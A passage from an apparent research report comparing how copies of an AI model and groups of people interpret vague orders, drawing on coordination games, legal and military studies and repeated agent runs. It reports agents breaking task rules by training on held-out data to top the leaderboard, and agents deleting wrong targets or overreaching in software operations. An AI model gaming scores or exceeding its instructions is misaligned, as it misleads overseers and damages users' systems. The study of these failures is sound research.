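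Cao tested openly available embedding models, not the OpenAI model behind the main hivemind results, so the size of the error in those results is uncertain. *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2025) tested a Google embedding model against human judgment. People judged whether the responses in each of 105 pairs were meaningfully different. Their judgments correlated with the embedding scores at 0.79 for creative writing, but only 0.43 for questions with one correct answer. The scores were therefore least reliable where a small difference in text can make an answer wrong, as it can in a database plan.

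Two copies can also read a goal the same way and write different text. For example, one might write a script that deletes the old records while the other writes a memo listing the records to delete. One-word answers avoid both problems because they either match or don't.

A better test could use labels, as Schaeffer and colleagues did for metaphors. Researchers could give copies an ambiguous order, collect their plans and label what each plan would do to the records. They could then calculate an agreement rate directly from the shares of plans that would delete, merge or archive the records.

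### Requests with no intended answer

The metaphor results would not show whether copies read a request the same way, even if ideas could be measured perfectly. Someone who asks for a metaphor about time usually has no particular one in mind, so a copy that writes about a river and a copy that writes about a thief have both understood the request and done what it asked. But a manager who wanted the customer records archived would say that the copy that deleted them had tried to do the wrong thing.

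*Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026), a survey of research on variety in models' outputs, treats variety as the goal in creative writing and brainstorming. Sameness is a fault in these tasks because it gives the user fewer ideas to choose from. When a task has one intended result, sameness is useful if the copies are right but dangerous if they are all wrong.

Jiang and colleagues also had a language model revise unclear or ambiguous requests as it sorted them, which removed some of the ambiguity relevant to this report. Some ambiguous everyday questions remained, but the study mainly measured what models do when they understand a request and can fulfill it in many acceptable ways.

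### What a strong default implies for orders

The writing studies are more relevant to orders with missing details than to orders with two meanings. Each copy told to clean up the old customer records has to choose a cutoff age, much as each copy writing a metaphor about time has to choose what to compare time to. If models have as strong a default for the cutoff as for the metaphor, most copies will choose the same age and a minority will choose others. Even a strong default may not be the cutoff the manager had in mind.

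The number of possible answers to a request is a poor guide to how much copies' answers will vary. Jiang and colleagues asked people how many reasonable answers each of 100 requests allowed. Where at least one person said more than 20, models' responses had an average similarity of 0.800, compared with 0.837 for the other requests. Most copies may therefore interpret an ambiguous goal the same way even when it has many possible readings.

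Defaults also partly persist when a request is reworded. Jiang and colleagues wrote four paraphrases of each of 30 requests and collected answers from 42 models. Responses to the same wording had an average similarity of 0.821, compared with 0.781 for different wordings of the same request. They considered the difference small, but if different ideas score about 0.71, as the reanalysis suggests, rewording removed roughly a third of the similarity above that level. Copies would probably agree less when they receive the same order in different words than when they receive identical text. The experiment did not test the larger differences in files and roles that copies have at work.

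A manager could ask the copies for more variety in case they all share a wrong default, but that can do harm when the task has one right answer. Jain and colleagues found that high temperatures and general requests for different answers led models to give an average of about two different answers in five responses to a factual question with one correct answer. Specifying what should vary, such as the genre of a story or the method for solving a math problem, worked better. But their prompting methods produced the alternatives within one response or conversation. Copies working separately can't see each other's answers, so they could all switch to the same alternative.

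A second model is only a partly independent check. In the multilingual study, two different models wrote less alike than two runs of one model, but more alike than two people. In the tests by Yang and colleagues, programs from different models also conflicted more often than programs from one model. A model from another company is therefore more likely than another copy to produce a different reading, but if the two models agree, it may only be because they have the same default.

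## Copies compared with people: matching games and a commander's intent

The studies of writing measured how similar copies' output is when they have no reason to match or differ. Games can test whether copies match more often when they try to, and whether they can avoid matching when they need to. Ballestero and colleagues tested both in November 2025 and had people play the same games.

The games used 12 open-ended questions, which asked for answers such as a city, a color, a car manufacturer or a positive number. There were three possible instructions: give any valid answer, give the same answer as a partner without communicating, or give a different answer from the partner. In the United States, 301 people each answered all 12 questions under one of these instructions, for $1 and a chance at another $1. Sixteen models answered each question 50 times under every instruction, each time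 in a fresh context.

| Players | Pick freely | Try to match | Try to differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 14% | 31% | 4% |
| Two copies of one model | 58% | 72% | 27% |
| Two different models | 36% | 52% | 8% |

The figures are agreement rates, averaged over the questions. Copies of one model matched more than twice as often as people when trying to match, and far more often than people when trying not to.

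### Finding a focal point

In 1960 the economist Thomas Schelling described how people can make the same choice without communicating. They look for a focal point, an option that stands out enough for each to expect the other to choose it. For example, two people who have to meet in Paris but haven't agreed where might both go to the Eiffel Tower.

The models' answers also moved toward options that stand out when they had to match. When they could name any positive number, 37% of their answers were 7, 33% were 42, and about 6% were 1. When they had to match, 79% were 1. They therefore did not match only by repeating a default answer.

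Copies of some models agreed much more often when they tried to match. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the agreement rate rose from 61% to 85%. But copies of Claude Sonnet 4 agreed 89% of the time when picking freely and only 79% when trying to match. The rates for Claude 3.5 Haiku and Phi-4, a small Microsoft model, also fell, by 5 and 4 percentage points.

These three models wrote almost no reasoning when picking freely, but thousands of sentences when trying to match. Written reasoning gives copies more places to diverge, which may explain the drop in agreement. It can't be the whole explanation, because Llama 3.3 also began to write out its reasoning, and its agreement rate rose from 68% to 81%.

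The instructions encouraged this difference, since only the prompts for matching and differing told the models to think thoroughly. When the researchers added the same advice to the free-choice prompt for the 14 models still available, agreement between copies fell from 57% to 45%. Because thinking longer made copies agree less when they had no reason to match, the rise from 58% to 72% probably understates how much the instruction to match helped.

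Telling the models that their partner was an identical copy had little effect on how often they agreed. Compared with the standard prompt, which described the partner as another language model, agreement rose by 1.7 percentage points in the matching game and fell by 2.0 points in the differing game. The change had a larger effect on the models' written reasoning, where they mentioned random choice more often when they had to differ from a copy.

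Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, found a smaller advantage for models. They used two sets of 14 multiple-choice questions from an earlier experiment with people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. Their main test pooled answers from seven models with downloadable weights, so it measured agreement within a mixed group. The models gave matching answers more often than people when both simply picked an answer. When both tried to match, the models did about as well as people on the Amsterdam questions but clearly worse on the Nottingham ones.

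The researchers attribute the gap to options that stand out to people for cultural reasons. Asking the models to choose the option most culturally relevant to humans raised their agreement to the human level or above, but asking for the option most salient to humans had little effect. Models from one family also agreed with each other much more than the mixed group, which fits the advantage Ballestero and colleagues found for copies.

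More reasoning did not help here either. At its higher reasoning settings, OpenAI's GPT-oss-120B often wrote a long argument and then fell back on an arbitrary rule, such as taking the first option in the list. That rule produces matching answers if every copy sees the options in the same order, but the researchers had shuffled them, so copies that followed it would choose different answers. Copies at work could also fail to match if their files list the same options in different orders.

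### When copies have to differ

Two people trying to give different answers gave the same one only 4% of the time, while copies of the same model did so 27% of the time. None of the 16 models did as well as people. The best, DeepSeek-R1, matched itself 11% of the time. The worst, Gemma 3 27B, matched itself 92% of the time when picking or trying to match, and 93% when trying to differ.

The models had plenty of alternatives, since most could list close to 100 valid answers where that many existed. In their reasoning, they often described the right strategy of choosing something obscure, but they tended to choose the same obscure thing. When the models had to differ, 20% of the shapes they named were pentagons, and 30% of the months were September.

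Ballestero and colleagues tried several ways to make the answers more varied. Raising the temperature helped, but even at the highest setting, copies were still better than people at matching answers and worse at giving different ones. This test covered the ten models that allowed extreme temperatures and still produced readable text at them.

The researchers also gave each copy the age, gender, occupation, ethnicity and education of one of the human players. This made the results more like people's, but the copies still matched too often when the task was to give different answers. A description of someone's background may change which answers a copy gives without supplying the memories and habits that make people's answers vary.

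Copies were better at giving different answers when each first wrote a list of up to 100 valid answers and then chose one from it at random. Two copies that did this matched 12% of the time, compared with 26% for the same models in the ordinary differing game. When the two followed different procedures, with only one using a list, they matched just 4% of the time, as rarely as two people.

### Crowding around a shared resource

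Copies that can't make different choices may do worse than independent workers, even when each choice is reasonable. Ballestero and colleagues illustrate this with two employers that use AI to screen job applicants. Each AI can study either applicants' CVs or their reference letters, which are equally informative but contain independent errors. In their calculation, 73% of the people hired are highly productive if the two systems study different types of document, but only 69% if both study the same type.

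Crowding can also overload a shared resource, such as a server that handles only a few requests at a time. Mori and Johnson (2026) studied this in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, using a standard puzzle about a bar that is worth visiting only when it isn't crowded. In each round, every agent decides without communicating whether to request one unit of the resource. An agent scores a point if it makes a request and there is enough for everyone, or if it stays away when there isn't.

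If four agents each flip a coin to decide whether to request one of two units, three or more will make a request, overloading the resource, in 31.25% of rounds. Groups of small models overloaded it in 53.8% of rounds, and groups of larger models in 72.5%. Mori and Johnson think this happens because agents that reason alike from the same history tend to make the same choice at the same time.

The experiment doesn't isolate that cause. The groups had only three or four agents, many runs mixed different personality descriptions, and other settings varied along with the size of the model. In another set of runs, three agents with the same personality competed for one unit of a resource. Cautious agents overloaded it in 25% of rounds and optimistic ones in 89%. Yet the round-to-round changes in these agents' choices were nearly uncorrelated with one another. The optimistic agents overloaded the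 resource because each requested it in most rounds, which can happen even if agents never change their choices together.

A shared habit like that is still a problem for copies. If a thousand copies all tend to query the customer database as often as they can, they may overload it without reasoning about one another.

### A match can still be wrong

In the matching game, two copies score a point whenever they give the same answer, whether it's Paris or Tokyo. But a person who gives an order means something by it, so copies can all read it the same way and still be wrong.

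On the question about car manufacturers, for example, models that had to match answered Toyota 98% of the time and Ford 2%. People given the same instruction said Ford 47% of the time and Toyota 23%. Two randomly chosen model answers would therefore match 96% of the time, and two people's answers roughly 30%. A model's answer would match a person's only about 23% of the time.

The prompt had told the models that their partner was another language model, so their answers were not mistakes. They might have said Ford if they had needed to match an American. Models and people shared a focal point on some questions, such as choosing a flower, where both mostly chose the rose and a model and a person would match about 80% of the time. But a copy carrying out an order always needs to match a person, and its agreement with other copies does not reliably predict whether it will.

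The games also make it clear that matching is the aim. A copy given a vague order usually isn't told to read it as other copies would, and may not notice that the order has a second reading. That situation is closer to free choice (58% agreement) than to deliberate matching (72%). Neither figure estimates how often copies would agree on an order. There are thousands of cities to choose from, while an order may have only two or three sensible readings, and the copies' files may favor one of them.

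*Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (Potter, Eisape and colleagues, 2026) includes a game that does have an intended answer. One model chose a secret word beginning with a given letter and gave a one-word hint, and the other had to guess the secret word. The researchers paired each of 23 models with itself and with every other model, making 276 pairs, and measured how similarly the two models in each pair represented the same texts internally.

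More similar pairs guessed correctly more often, with the predicted number of correct guesses about 66% higher for the most similar pair than for the least similar one. More similar pairs also did better in three economic games that reward cooperation, but they tended to produce less novel stories, poems and ideas. The link with similarity remained after the researchers accounted for the models' size and for differences in their ability.

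This supports part of the claim that copies would communicate well. A copy may interpret a short message from another copy more easily than an unrelated model would. But the trend comes mostly from pairs of different models, and similarity to each other wouldn't necessarily help copies interpret an order from a manager outside the group.

### What officers do with a commander's intent

People often have to follow an order in circumstances its author did not foresee. The US Army tries to prepare for this by having commanders state their intent, which covers the purpose of an operation and the result they want. If the plan fails, subordinates can then choose another way to serve the same purpose.

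An experiment reported in 2000 tested this in four active-duty battalions. Each battalion commander received a brigade's order to defend an area and be ready to counterattack. The commander and staff had a week to turn it into a battalion order that included a statement of intent. Four company commanders in each battalion then spent a week on their own plans and briefed the battalion commander on them.

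An investigator next wrote two reports of unexpected events for each battalion. In one, the companies could no longer carry out their assigned tasks but could still achieve the battalion commander's larger aim. In the other, the companies had succeeded easily and had to decide what to do next. The battalion commanders said what they expected each company commander to do, and the company commanders said what they would do. The statements of intent contained enough information to guide the decision in both cases.

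The battalion commanders judged that 17 of the 32 decisions, or 53%, matched their intent. Even that figure overstates the agreement. In three of the 17 cases, the company commander had misinterpreted the available information and reached the expected decision by coincidence. In three others, the decision was substantially different, but the battalion commander accepted it because the company commander was thinking along the right lines. If those six are not counted as matches, the rate falls to 34%.

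The company commanders had served under their battalion commanders for between a week and 21 months, and there was no sign that longer service helped. But 32 decisions are too few for a precise estimate. Even if the decisions were independent, 17 matches would be consistent with a true rate of about 36% to 69%.

Some of the mismatches came from poor judgment rather than a different reading. One officer wanted to move a unit when there was no time, and others overlooked information about the enemy or refused to act without more of it. Some kept to their assigned task although an event elsewhere threatened the larger aim. In other cases, a battalion commander and a company commander disagreed about what a standard military term meant. The officers who matched their commander's intent had referred to the written statement, while the others generally had not.

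A short statement of intent can be clearer than a long one. Before a training exercise, one brigade commander wrote a detailed statement of intent that mostly told each unit what to do. When a battalion commander asked for clarification, the brigade commander replied that if this unit failed, another couldn't get through. That answer gave the purpose of the task, which the battalion commander could use even if the plan changed.

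### How people read contracts

Insurance contracts provide another test, because they apply general words to events their drafters may not have considered. In *False Consensus Bias in Contract Interpretation*, Solan, Rosenblatt and Osherson (2008) used two terms that courts had interpreted inconsistently. In one story, workers fell ill after inhaling contaminated sand, and readers had to decide whether "pollution" had caused the harm. In the other, blasting at a ski resort damaged a nearby house, and readers had to decide whether the cause was "earth movement".

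The researchers gave one of these stories to each of 120 people waiting at a concession stand in a park and 64 judges at a conference. The last column shows the probability, calculated from the counts, that two people from the same group gave the same answer.

| Group and term | Yes | No | Can't decide | Two people agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public, pollution | 27 | 25 | 8 | 38% |
| Public, earth movement | 24 | 24 | 12 | 35% |
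| Judges, pollution | 4 | 20 | 9 | 44% |
| Judges, earth movement | 7 | 22 | 2 | 54% |

Someone who can't decide has not adopted a reading, much like a copy that stops to ask. Among those who did decide, two members of the public agreed 49% of the time on each term. Two judges agreed 71% of the time on pollution and 62% on earth movement. Legal training and experience may have led the judges to read such terms more uniformly, but they still disagreed often.

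Both groups also thought their own answers were more common than they were, an error psychologists call false consensus bias. On average, members of the public overestimated others' agreement with them by 19 percentage points for pollution and 24 for earth movement. Judges overestimated agreement among judges by 26 and 15 points. The seven judges who answered yes on earth movement made up 23% of their group, but on average they expected 71% of judges to agree with them.

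Waldon, Brodsky and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting consensus in legal document interpretation*, repeated the test with 1,380 people and a wider range of insurance terms. They wrote 46 sets of stories, each with a version the policy should cover, one it should not, and one open to dispute. In one disputed story, a policy covered damage "from" strong winds, and the wind had driven waves into a house. On the disputed versions, people overestimated agreement with their own answers by an average of 15 points.

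The researchers also misjudged some of their own examples. People said yes 89% of the time to stories meant to be clearly covered, but said no only 72% of the time to stories meant to be clearly excluded. So even people who try to write an unambiguous case can fail to anticipate how others will read it.

This study also comes close to giving people and a model the same ambiguous text. Waldon and colleagues asked whether a language model could predict how far people would agree about each story. Without examples of people's answers, its predictions were unreliable. With examples, they improved considerably but were still far from dependable. The test used a model from 2023 or earlier and did not measure how often copies of the model would disagree with each other about a claim.

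False consensus bias is a problem whether a manager's staff are people or copies. A manager who thinks "clean up the old customer records" has one obvious meaning is unlikely to explain it. A varied staff may reveal the mistake by coming back with different plans, but copies that all share one reading would not.

### How people use everyday words

People's readings also differ because common words mean slightly different things to different people. Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, asked 1,799 people to compare familiar animals or American politicians. A typical question was whether a finch is more similar to a whale or a penguin. Each person answered 36 such questions about one animal or politician, and answered each question twice.

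People gave the same answer both times in 88% of cases. The paper reports 50% agreement between different people, with averages for individual words ranging from 33% to 62%. That measure can't be a simple agreement rate, because on a question with two options, two randomly chosen people must agree at least half the time on average, even if the group is evenly split. The contrast with 88% still suggests that people differed in stable ways and were not just guessing.

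The researchers then used a statistical model to group people who answered alike, allowing for inconsistency in each person's own answers. They estimated that even common nouns have at least ten to thirty measurably different variants of meaning in the population. Two randomly chosen people had the same variant about 14% to 70% of the time for the animals and 13% to 33% for the politicians. In a second experiment, 1,000 people answered yes-or-no questions such as whether a finch is smart, and the researchers found a similar number of variants.

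People were largely unaware of these differences. On most questions, they expected about two thirds of others to agree with them, regardless of how many actually did. Even people who gave a very rare answer tended to think they were in the majority.

*A Mixture Approach to Vagueness and Ambiguity* (2013) describes two ways people can differ over what a word covers. Some people are stricter than others about what belongs in a category. But for most of the eight everyday categories in the study, people also fell into groups that used different criteria. Employees who receive the order about old customer records could differ in both ways. Two of them might measure a record's age from the customer's last purchase but choose different cutoffs, while a third measures it from the record's creation date.

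Copies with the same weights and context have no such lasting differences in how they understand "old". This removes a source of disagreement that affects any human staff. But if the model's usual meaning is wrong, it also removes the chance that one worker happens to use the word as the manager does.

### Why the rates are not comparable

The 72% for copies and the 53% for Army officers measure different things, so the difference between them is not evidence that copies follow orders better. The Army figure is how often a subordinate's decision matched a superior's intent, while the figure for copies is how often they matched each other in a game where no answer was wrong.

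In the invented customer-records example, two copies agree 66.5% of the time whatever the manager wanted. But 80% of copies follow the manager's intent if the manager wanted deletion, and only 5% do if the manager wanted archiving.

The studies of people also used difficult cases. Solan and colleagues used terms that had divided the courts, and the Army experiment used events that made the original plan inadequate. Ordinary contracts and routine orders would probably produce more agreement. The questions in the matching games were easy to understand, so the players' disagreements did not come from misunderstanding the task.

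The Army experiment suggests a fair way to compare copies with people. A manager could write an order and privately record what the workers should do in several unexpected situations. Employees and copies would then receive the same order, files and reports of what had happened. The manager would judge their decisions without knowing who had made them. Researchers could compare how often each group followed the manager's intent and, separately, how often its members agreed with each other. They would need to repeat the test with many managers, because a model's usual reading might suit one manager's way of writing but not another's.

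## Repeated runs of one agent on a vague task

In the matching games, each copy gave one answer. An agent doing a task takes many steps and has to decide things the instructions left open, such as which file to open first or what to do about a customer with two addresses. Each choice affects what the copy sees next. For example, a copy that opens the company's privacy policy first will know the retention rules when it reaches the oldest records, while one that starts with the database may delete those records before it reads the rules.

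*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) describes two runs of one agent on the same software bug at temperature zero. The runs wrote the same first 93 tokens, then diverged into different strategies, and only one fixed the bug. The researchers expect longer runs to diverge more in meaning because each difference affects the next step, but they did not measure this. Runs can also converge again during long tasks. Two copies that search the files in different orders may both eventually find the privacy policy, and a failing test can lead them to the same line of code.

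An average success rate shows little about how much an agent's results vary on each task. In one experiment in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026), an agent running GPT-5 attempted each of a set of everyday computer tasks ten times. It succeeded at least once on about 78% of the tasks but all ten times on only about 36%, so its results were mixed on roughly 42%.

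The researchers removed chance from the choice of tokens by running three smaller models at temperature zero, with arithmetic that does not depend on the server's load. Each model still solved some tasks in only some of its three runs. An agent's surroundings can also change its results. When two of Claude Sonnet 4.6's three runs had cosmetic changes to the desktop, the share of tasks it solved in all three runs fell from 61.2% to 55.7%.

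### Effort, route and score

An agent's work can vary a great deal between runs even when it interprets the task the same way. Trivedi and Schmitt (2026), in *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?*, gave Claude Code 33 programming tasks in two versions of the code, with ten runs of each. In 9.7% of runs, the agent did over 50% more or less work than the median for the same task. The task descriptions spelled out the required behavior, so the runs probably differed in effort rather than aim.

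In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) had six models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, do 19 short office tasks ten times each with simulated tools. One score measured how similar the sequences of tools were across runs, and another how often the details passed to each tool, such as a name or a date, matched. Four tasks were deliberately vague, such as "Help me prepare for my meetings tomorrow". On these, the scores were 0.79 for tools and 0.52 for details, compared with 0.89 and 0.72 on the other tasks.

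Vague requests probably make agents act less alike, though the evidence comes from only four tasks. Neither score measures whether two runs had different aims. Many differences in detail were trivial, such as "Alice" versus "alice", and they had no clear link to success. Runs that used different tools, however, failed more often.

Yagubyan also found that the first difference between runs came in the first two steps 60% of the time, and suggests that a monitor could check just those steps. But easy tasks took an average of 1.9 tool calls and hard ones 3.0, so there were few later steps in which runs could diverge. The result is therefore weak evidence about tasks with hundreds of steps.

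An agent's final score can vary between runs even when the goal is clear. In *Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026), agents had to improve a program that predicts which flights will leave late. The researchers ran each of the six pairings of three harnesses (the software that gives a model its tools and controls its input) and two models 52 times. They scored each program on a million flights the agents had not seen, by how often it rated a late flight as more likely to be late than a punctual one.

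The starting program scored 0.715, and the six pairings averaged between 0.736 and 0.746. The best and worst averages differed by 0.0095, less than the standard deviation of a typical pairing's own runs, 0.0107. In a comparison of two harnesses on the same model with three runs each, the weaker one would have come out ahead 28% to 44% of the time. None of this variation shows a disagreement about the goal, since the agents were trying to raise the same score in every run.

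Ten of the 312 runs broke the task's written rules. Five of them trained on data reserved for checking the program, and four of those five came from one pairing, whose other 48 runs had the same instructions and did not do this. The rule was clear, so these runs disobeyed it rather than reading it in a second sensible way. The seven highest scores in the experiment all came from runs that broke the rules, so a company that ran many copies and kept the best-scoring result would have kept one of those.

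### One question, one dataset, many runs

Data analysis is a better test of whether repeated runs interpret a task the same way, because a research question often leaves open what to measure. Researchers have also given the same data and question to many human teams, so the agent's runs can be compared with the teams' analyses.

In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) had 150 Claude Code agents analyze ten years of trading in a large US stock fund. Each agent tested six claims about the market, including whether trading volume had changed. The researchers isolated the agents from one another because some had found and copied others' results in trial runs.

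The agents read the question differently because "volume" can mean the number of shares traded or their value in dollars. Agents that measured dollars typically found growth of 6.1% a year, while agents that counted shares found a decline of 4.6%. The choice of measure explained 95% of the variation in the agents' answers. Both results can be right, since the dollar value can rise while the number of shares falls if the price goes up.

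Sixty of the 150 agents counted shares, so two agents picked at random would choose the same measure at most about 52% of the time. That figure combines two models, with 100 agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 50 running Claude Opus 4.6, so it doesn't measure how often copies of one model agree. To test whether the market had become more efficient, 87% of the Sonnet agents measured how much price changes depend on earlier ones, while every Opus agent compared price swings over shorter and longer periods. On that question, two Sonnet agents would choose the same type of measure at least 76% of the time, and two Opus agents always would. A Sonnet agent and an Opus agent would match at most 13% of the time.

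All 150 agents also chose the same method, fitting a trend line to the data. In an earlier study, 164 human teams worked on similar questions, and 58% of them calculated relative changes instead. The agents' instructions asked for an average change per year, which may have steered them toward a trend line. Still, a reader who saw only the agents' reports would not have learned that another method was common.

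Feedback did not get the agents to agree on what "volume" meant. After they received written reviews from other AI agents, 42% changed their measures, but the spread of answers stayed about the same. The agents then saw the five top-rated reports, after which 87% of those measuring dollars switched to shares and 68% of those counting shares switched to dollars.

Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, come closer to testing identical copies. They ran Claude Code (Opus 4.7) and Codex (GPT-5.5) 20 times each on a question that 73 human teams had already studied with the same survey data: does greater immigration reduce public support for social policy? The question doesn't specify whether "immigration" means the number of immigrants living in a country or the number arriving, which of the survey's several policies to consider (they include housing and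 pensions), or how much evidence counts as support for the claim. The last column is calculated from the counts.

| Analysts | Found support for the claim | Two agree on the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, 20 runs | 2 | 81% |
| Codex, 20 runs | 3 | 73% |
| Human teams, 72 with a verdict | 8 | 80% |

Copies of one model were therefore no more uniform in their conclusions than separate teams of researchers, though this is based on only 20 runs. Most runs reached the same verdict after different amounts of work. Claude Code tried between 14 and 107 statistical models per run, and Codex between 2 and 58. Codex's choices of method varied much less than the human teams' choices, while Claude Code's varied about as much.

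Across its runs, Claude Code also defaulted to putting the number of immigrants and the number of arrivals into the same main model. None of the 342 models from a sample of 20 human teams included both.

The runs may have disagreed partly because the task didn't define what counts as support. Eleven of Claude Code's 20 plans set a rule for this in advance, and all 11 of those runs concluded that the claim lacked support. The two runs that found support were among the nine without such a rule. With only two such runs, this could be chance, but a later experiment fits the same explanation. When the researchers told Claude Code to pick the results that best matched the claim, it found support in 18 of 20 runs, although its estimates had hardly changed, and more of its plans left out the rule. The number of Codex runs that found support rose only from three to five.

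A milder change of context, telling the agents that they believed immigration reduces support for social policies, had less effect. Supportive verdicts rose from two to five for Claude Code and from three to four for Codex, which is within the range of chance. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) found a stronger effect in four other fields, where agents assigned opposing beliefs often reached opposing conclusions from the same data. On some tasks, copies whose files contain different opinions may therefore disagree more than they did in these 20 runs.

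Defining the question more precisely does not remove all the disagreement. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) told agents exactly what quantity to estimate in each of three datasets. One dataset came from a study in which 20 of 29 human teams had found that soccer referees gave dark-skinned players significantly more red cards. Nearly 5,000 runs still reached conflicting conclusions, even after an AI auditor rejected the third it judged invalid. Because the quantity was fixed, the remaining disagreement was mostly about method. The runs combined four models and five ways of framing the task, from skeptical to openly seeking confirmation, so their results vary more than those of copies of one model given one prompt. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) tested six models on a single analysis and found that runs with the same model and settings produced different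 output.

### Instructions with something missing

Benchmarks of vague instructions usually start from a complete task, then remove or blur part of it. *LHAW* comes closest to measuring how often repeated runs of one agent interpret a task differently. It created 233 vague versions of 13 office tasks and ran agents on each version several times.

In 54 cases, or 23%, at least one run succeeded and the runs ended in different states. In 15 cases, every run succeeded, so the agents had reliably guessed what was missing. In 18 cases, the agents showed their version of semantic collapse, with every run reaching the same wrong result by completing an unintended task that the shortened instruction also described. For example, if someone removes the ages from "find all users between 18 and 34", every copy may sensibly list all users.

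No run succeeded in the other 146 cases. Some of those runs may also have ended in different states, so 23% is a minimum for the share of vague tasks on which results varied. But agents seldom completed the original tasks in full, so difficulty may explain many of the failures. Because the states record only which parts of a task an agent completed, two runs with different readings can end in the same state.

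*AM-Bench* ran 20 combinations of model and harness on 48 tasks, three times for each version of a task. It scores every run against one intended task, so its results mostly show whether runs succeeded. In one vague version, a request to count the lines in a file became a request for a suitable summary. If one run counts words instead and another crashes, the benchmark records both as failures, although only the first has read the goal differently.

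The version with missing constraints shows a shared reading more clearly. Agents finished 77.5% of these tasks, but none of the 2,880 runs both finished the task and obeyed the unstated rules. The agents acted as if anything not forbidden was allowed, as a person who hadn't been told the rules might well have done.

*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests instructions much like the one about old customer records. Its 69 tasks come from software operations, such as deleting old code branches or silencing an alert. The researchers wrote 32 versions of each instruction, varying how clearly it stated the action, how precisely it identified the target and how much damage a mistake could do. A vague version might say "the old one" when several items fit.

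Across five combinations of agent and model, the agent changed the wrong thing or went further than necessary in 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which it acted. Changing the wrong thing is better evidence of a misreading, because an agent that understood the instruction can still go too far through a careless command. Agents changed the wrong thing much more often when the instruction did not identify the target. Warnings of greater potential damage did little to stop agents from acting.

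These rates combine many different prompts, so they don't show how often two copies would pick the same target. If half the runs of an instruction delete the wrong branch, those runs might all delete the same one, which would leave a manager with one branch to restore. They might also each delete a different one, and then the manager could have to restore every branch that fits the description.

### Whether stronger models vary less

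More capable models seem to vary less on tasks with a right answer. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) counted the different sequences of actions that agents took on the same task. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the most accurate of four models, averaged 2.3 sequences, and Llama 3.1 70B averaged 4.2. The pattern has exceptions. In Yagubyan's tests, GPT-4.1-mini, a cheaper version of GPT-4.1, was at least as consistent as the full model in its choice of tools, though Llama 3.3 70B was the least consistent.

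Part of this pattern arises because runs that nearly always succeed have little room to differ. Easy tasks also make runs both more accurate and more alike. Constant failure can also produce low variation. *SWE-NFI* (2026) asks agents to improve working code, for example by making it faster, and one agent using GPT-4.1 was perfectly consistent because it scored zero in all five runs.

The same thing happened with vague tasks in *AM-Bench*. GPT-5.6 Sol had mixed results in about 14% of its groups of three runs, compared with 29% for DeepSeek V4 Flash. But it failed all three runs in 76% of groups, compared with 60% for DeepSeek V4 Flash. GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the two best models when the instructions were complete, so its skill at the task did not help it recover the missing information.

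These results don't establish that stronger models vary less in how they interpret a vague task. In Gao and Xiao's study, the Opus agents were more consistent than the Sonnet agents in how they measured efficiency, but that result compares only two models on one question. A model that can identify more possible meanings could also vary more, as happened with questions that had several right answers. *Measuring Cross-Task Behavioral Consistency in Language Model Agents* (2026) found that an agent that handles one task the same way every time may still approach similar tasks differently.

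### What asking the manager can fix

Clearer instructions remove some of the inconsistency between runs, but most of it remains. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues rewrote their computer tasks to state what the automatic grader would check. The table gives the average success rate and the share of tasks the agent completed in all three runs. The two figures would be equal if the agent either always completed or always failed each task.

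| Model | Original, average | Original, all three | Clarified, average | Clarified, all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 57.6% | 45.4% | 68.1% | 57.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.2% | 61.2% | 73.1% | 67.3% |
| Kimi 2.5 | 50.8% | 35.7% | 55.5% | 38.2% |

The gap between the two figures shrank from 12.2 to 10.5 points for GPT-5 and from 9.0 to 5.8 for Claude, but grew from 15.1 to 17.3 for Kimi. These instructions were better than most managers could write, because the researchers could see the grading code. Much of the variation in these tasks therefore came from something other than unclear wording.

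An agent must notice that information is missing before it can ask for it. *LHAW* gave agents a simulated user who answered questions about the deleted information and otherwise told them to use their judgment. On one set of tasks that Claude Opus 4.5 could solve with full instructions, deleting two pieces of information cut its success rate to 38.7%, and being able to ask raised it to 80.6%. These figures count a task as solved if any of three runs succeeds, so they don't measure whether the runs became consistent.

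Agents may be less likely to ask for clarification when a detail is vague than when it is missing. *LHAW* found that wording such as "the file" often led agents to make confident but wrong assumptions, whereas deleting the detail altogether could make the gap easier to notice. The order to clean up the old customer records is vague in this way, because "old" seems to give a criterion but doesn't specify which records qualify.

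Whether a copy asks for clarification can also depend on its harness, the software it runs in. In *AM-Bench*, agents asked in 26.6% of runs on vague tasks with one harness and in 8.5% to 10.7% with the other three, averaged over the same five models. The paper estimates that if every agent that asked then did as well as it had with full instructions, success would rise by 24.1 percentage points when the goal was missing, but only by about three when the constraints were unclear or missing. A copy has little reason to ask about a constraint such as a legal hold if it can finish the job without knowing about it.

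Suppose that a hundred of the thousand copies ask about the customer records before starting, and the other 900 go ahead with their own readings. Some of the hundred may ask how old a record must be, and others whether to delete it or merge it. If the manager answers each copy separately, these two groups will disagree because they asked different questions. The first will know the cutoff but may still delete records that the manager wanted to keep. The second will know to merge duplicates but will have to guess the cutoff.

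*AM-Bench*'s clarification rate measures the share of runs that ask a question, but not what they ask about. Researchers could measure how much copies differ in what they ask by recording the questions from repeated runs of one vague order and calculating how often two runs ask about the same missing detail. They would also need to count the runs that ask nothing, since those copies will act before the manager explains anything.

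## Copies working side by side

Each run in those experiments had its own version of the task, so one run's misreading could not damage another's work. But when copies share a project, they may build parts that clash if they read the goal differently, or all start on the same part if they make the same choices.

### Parts that don't fit

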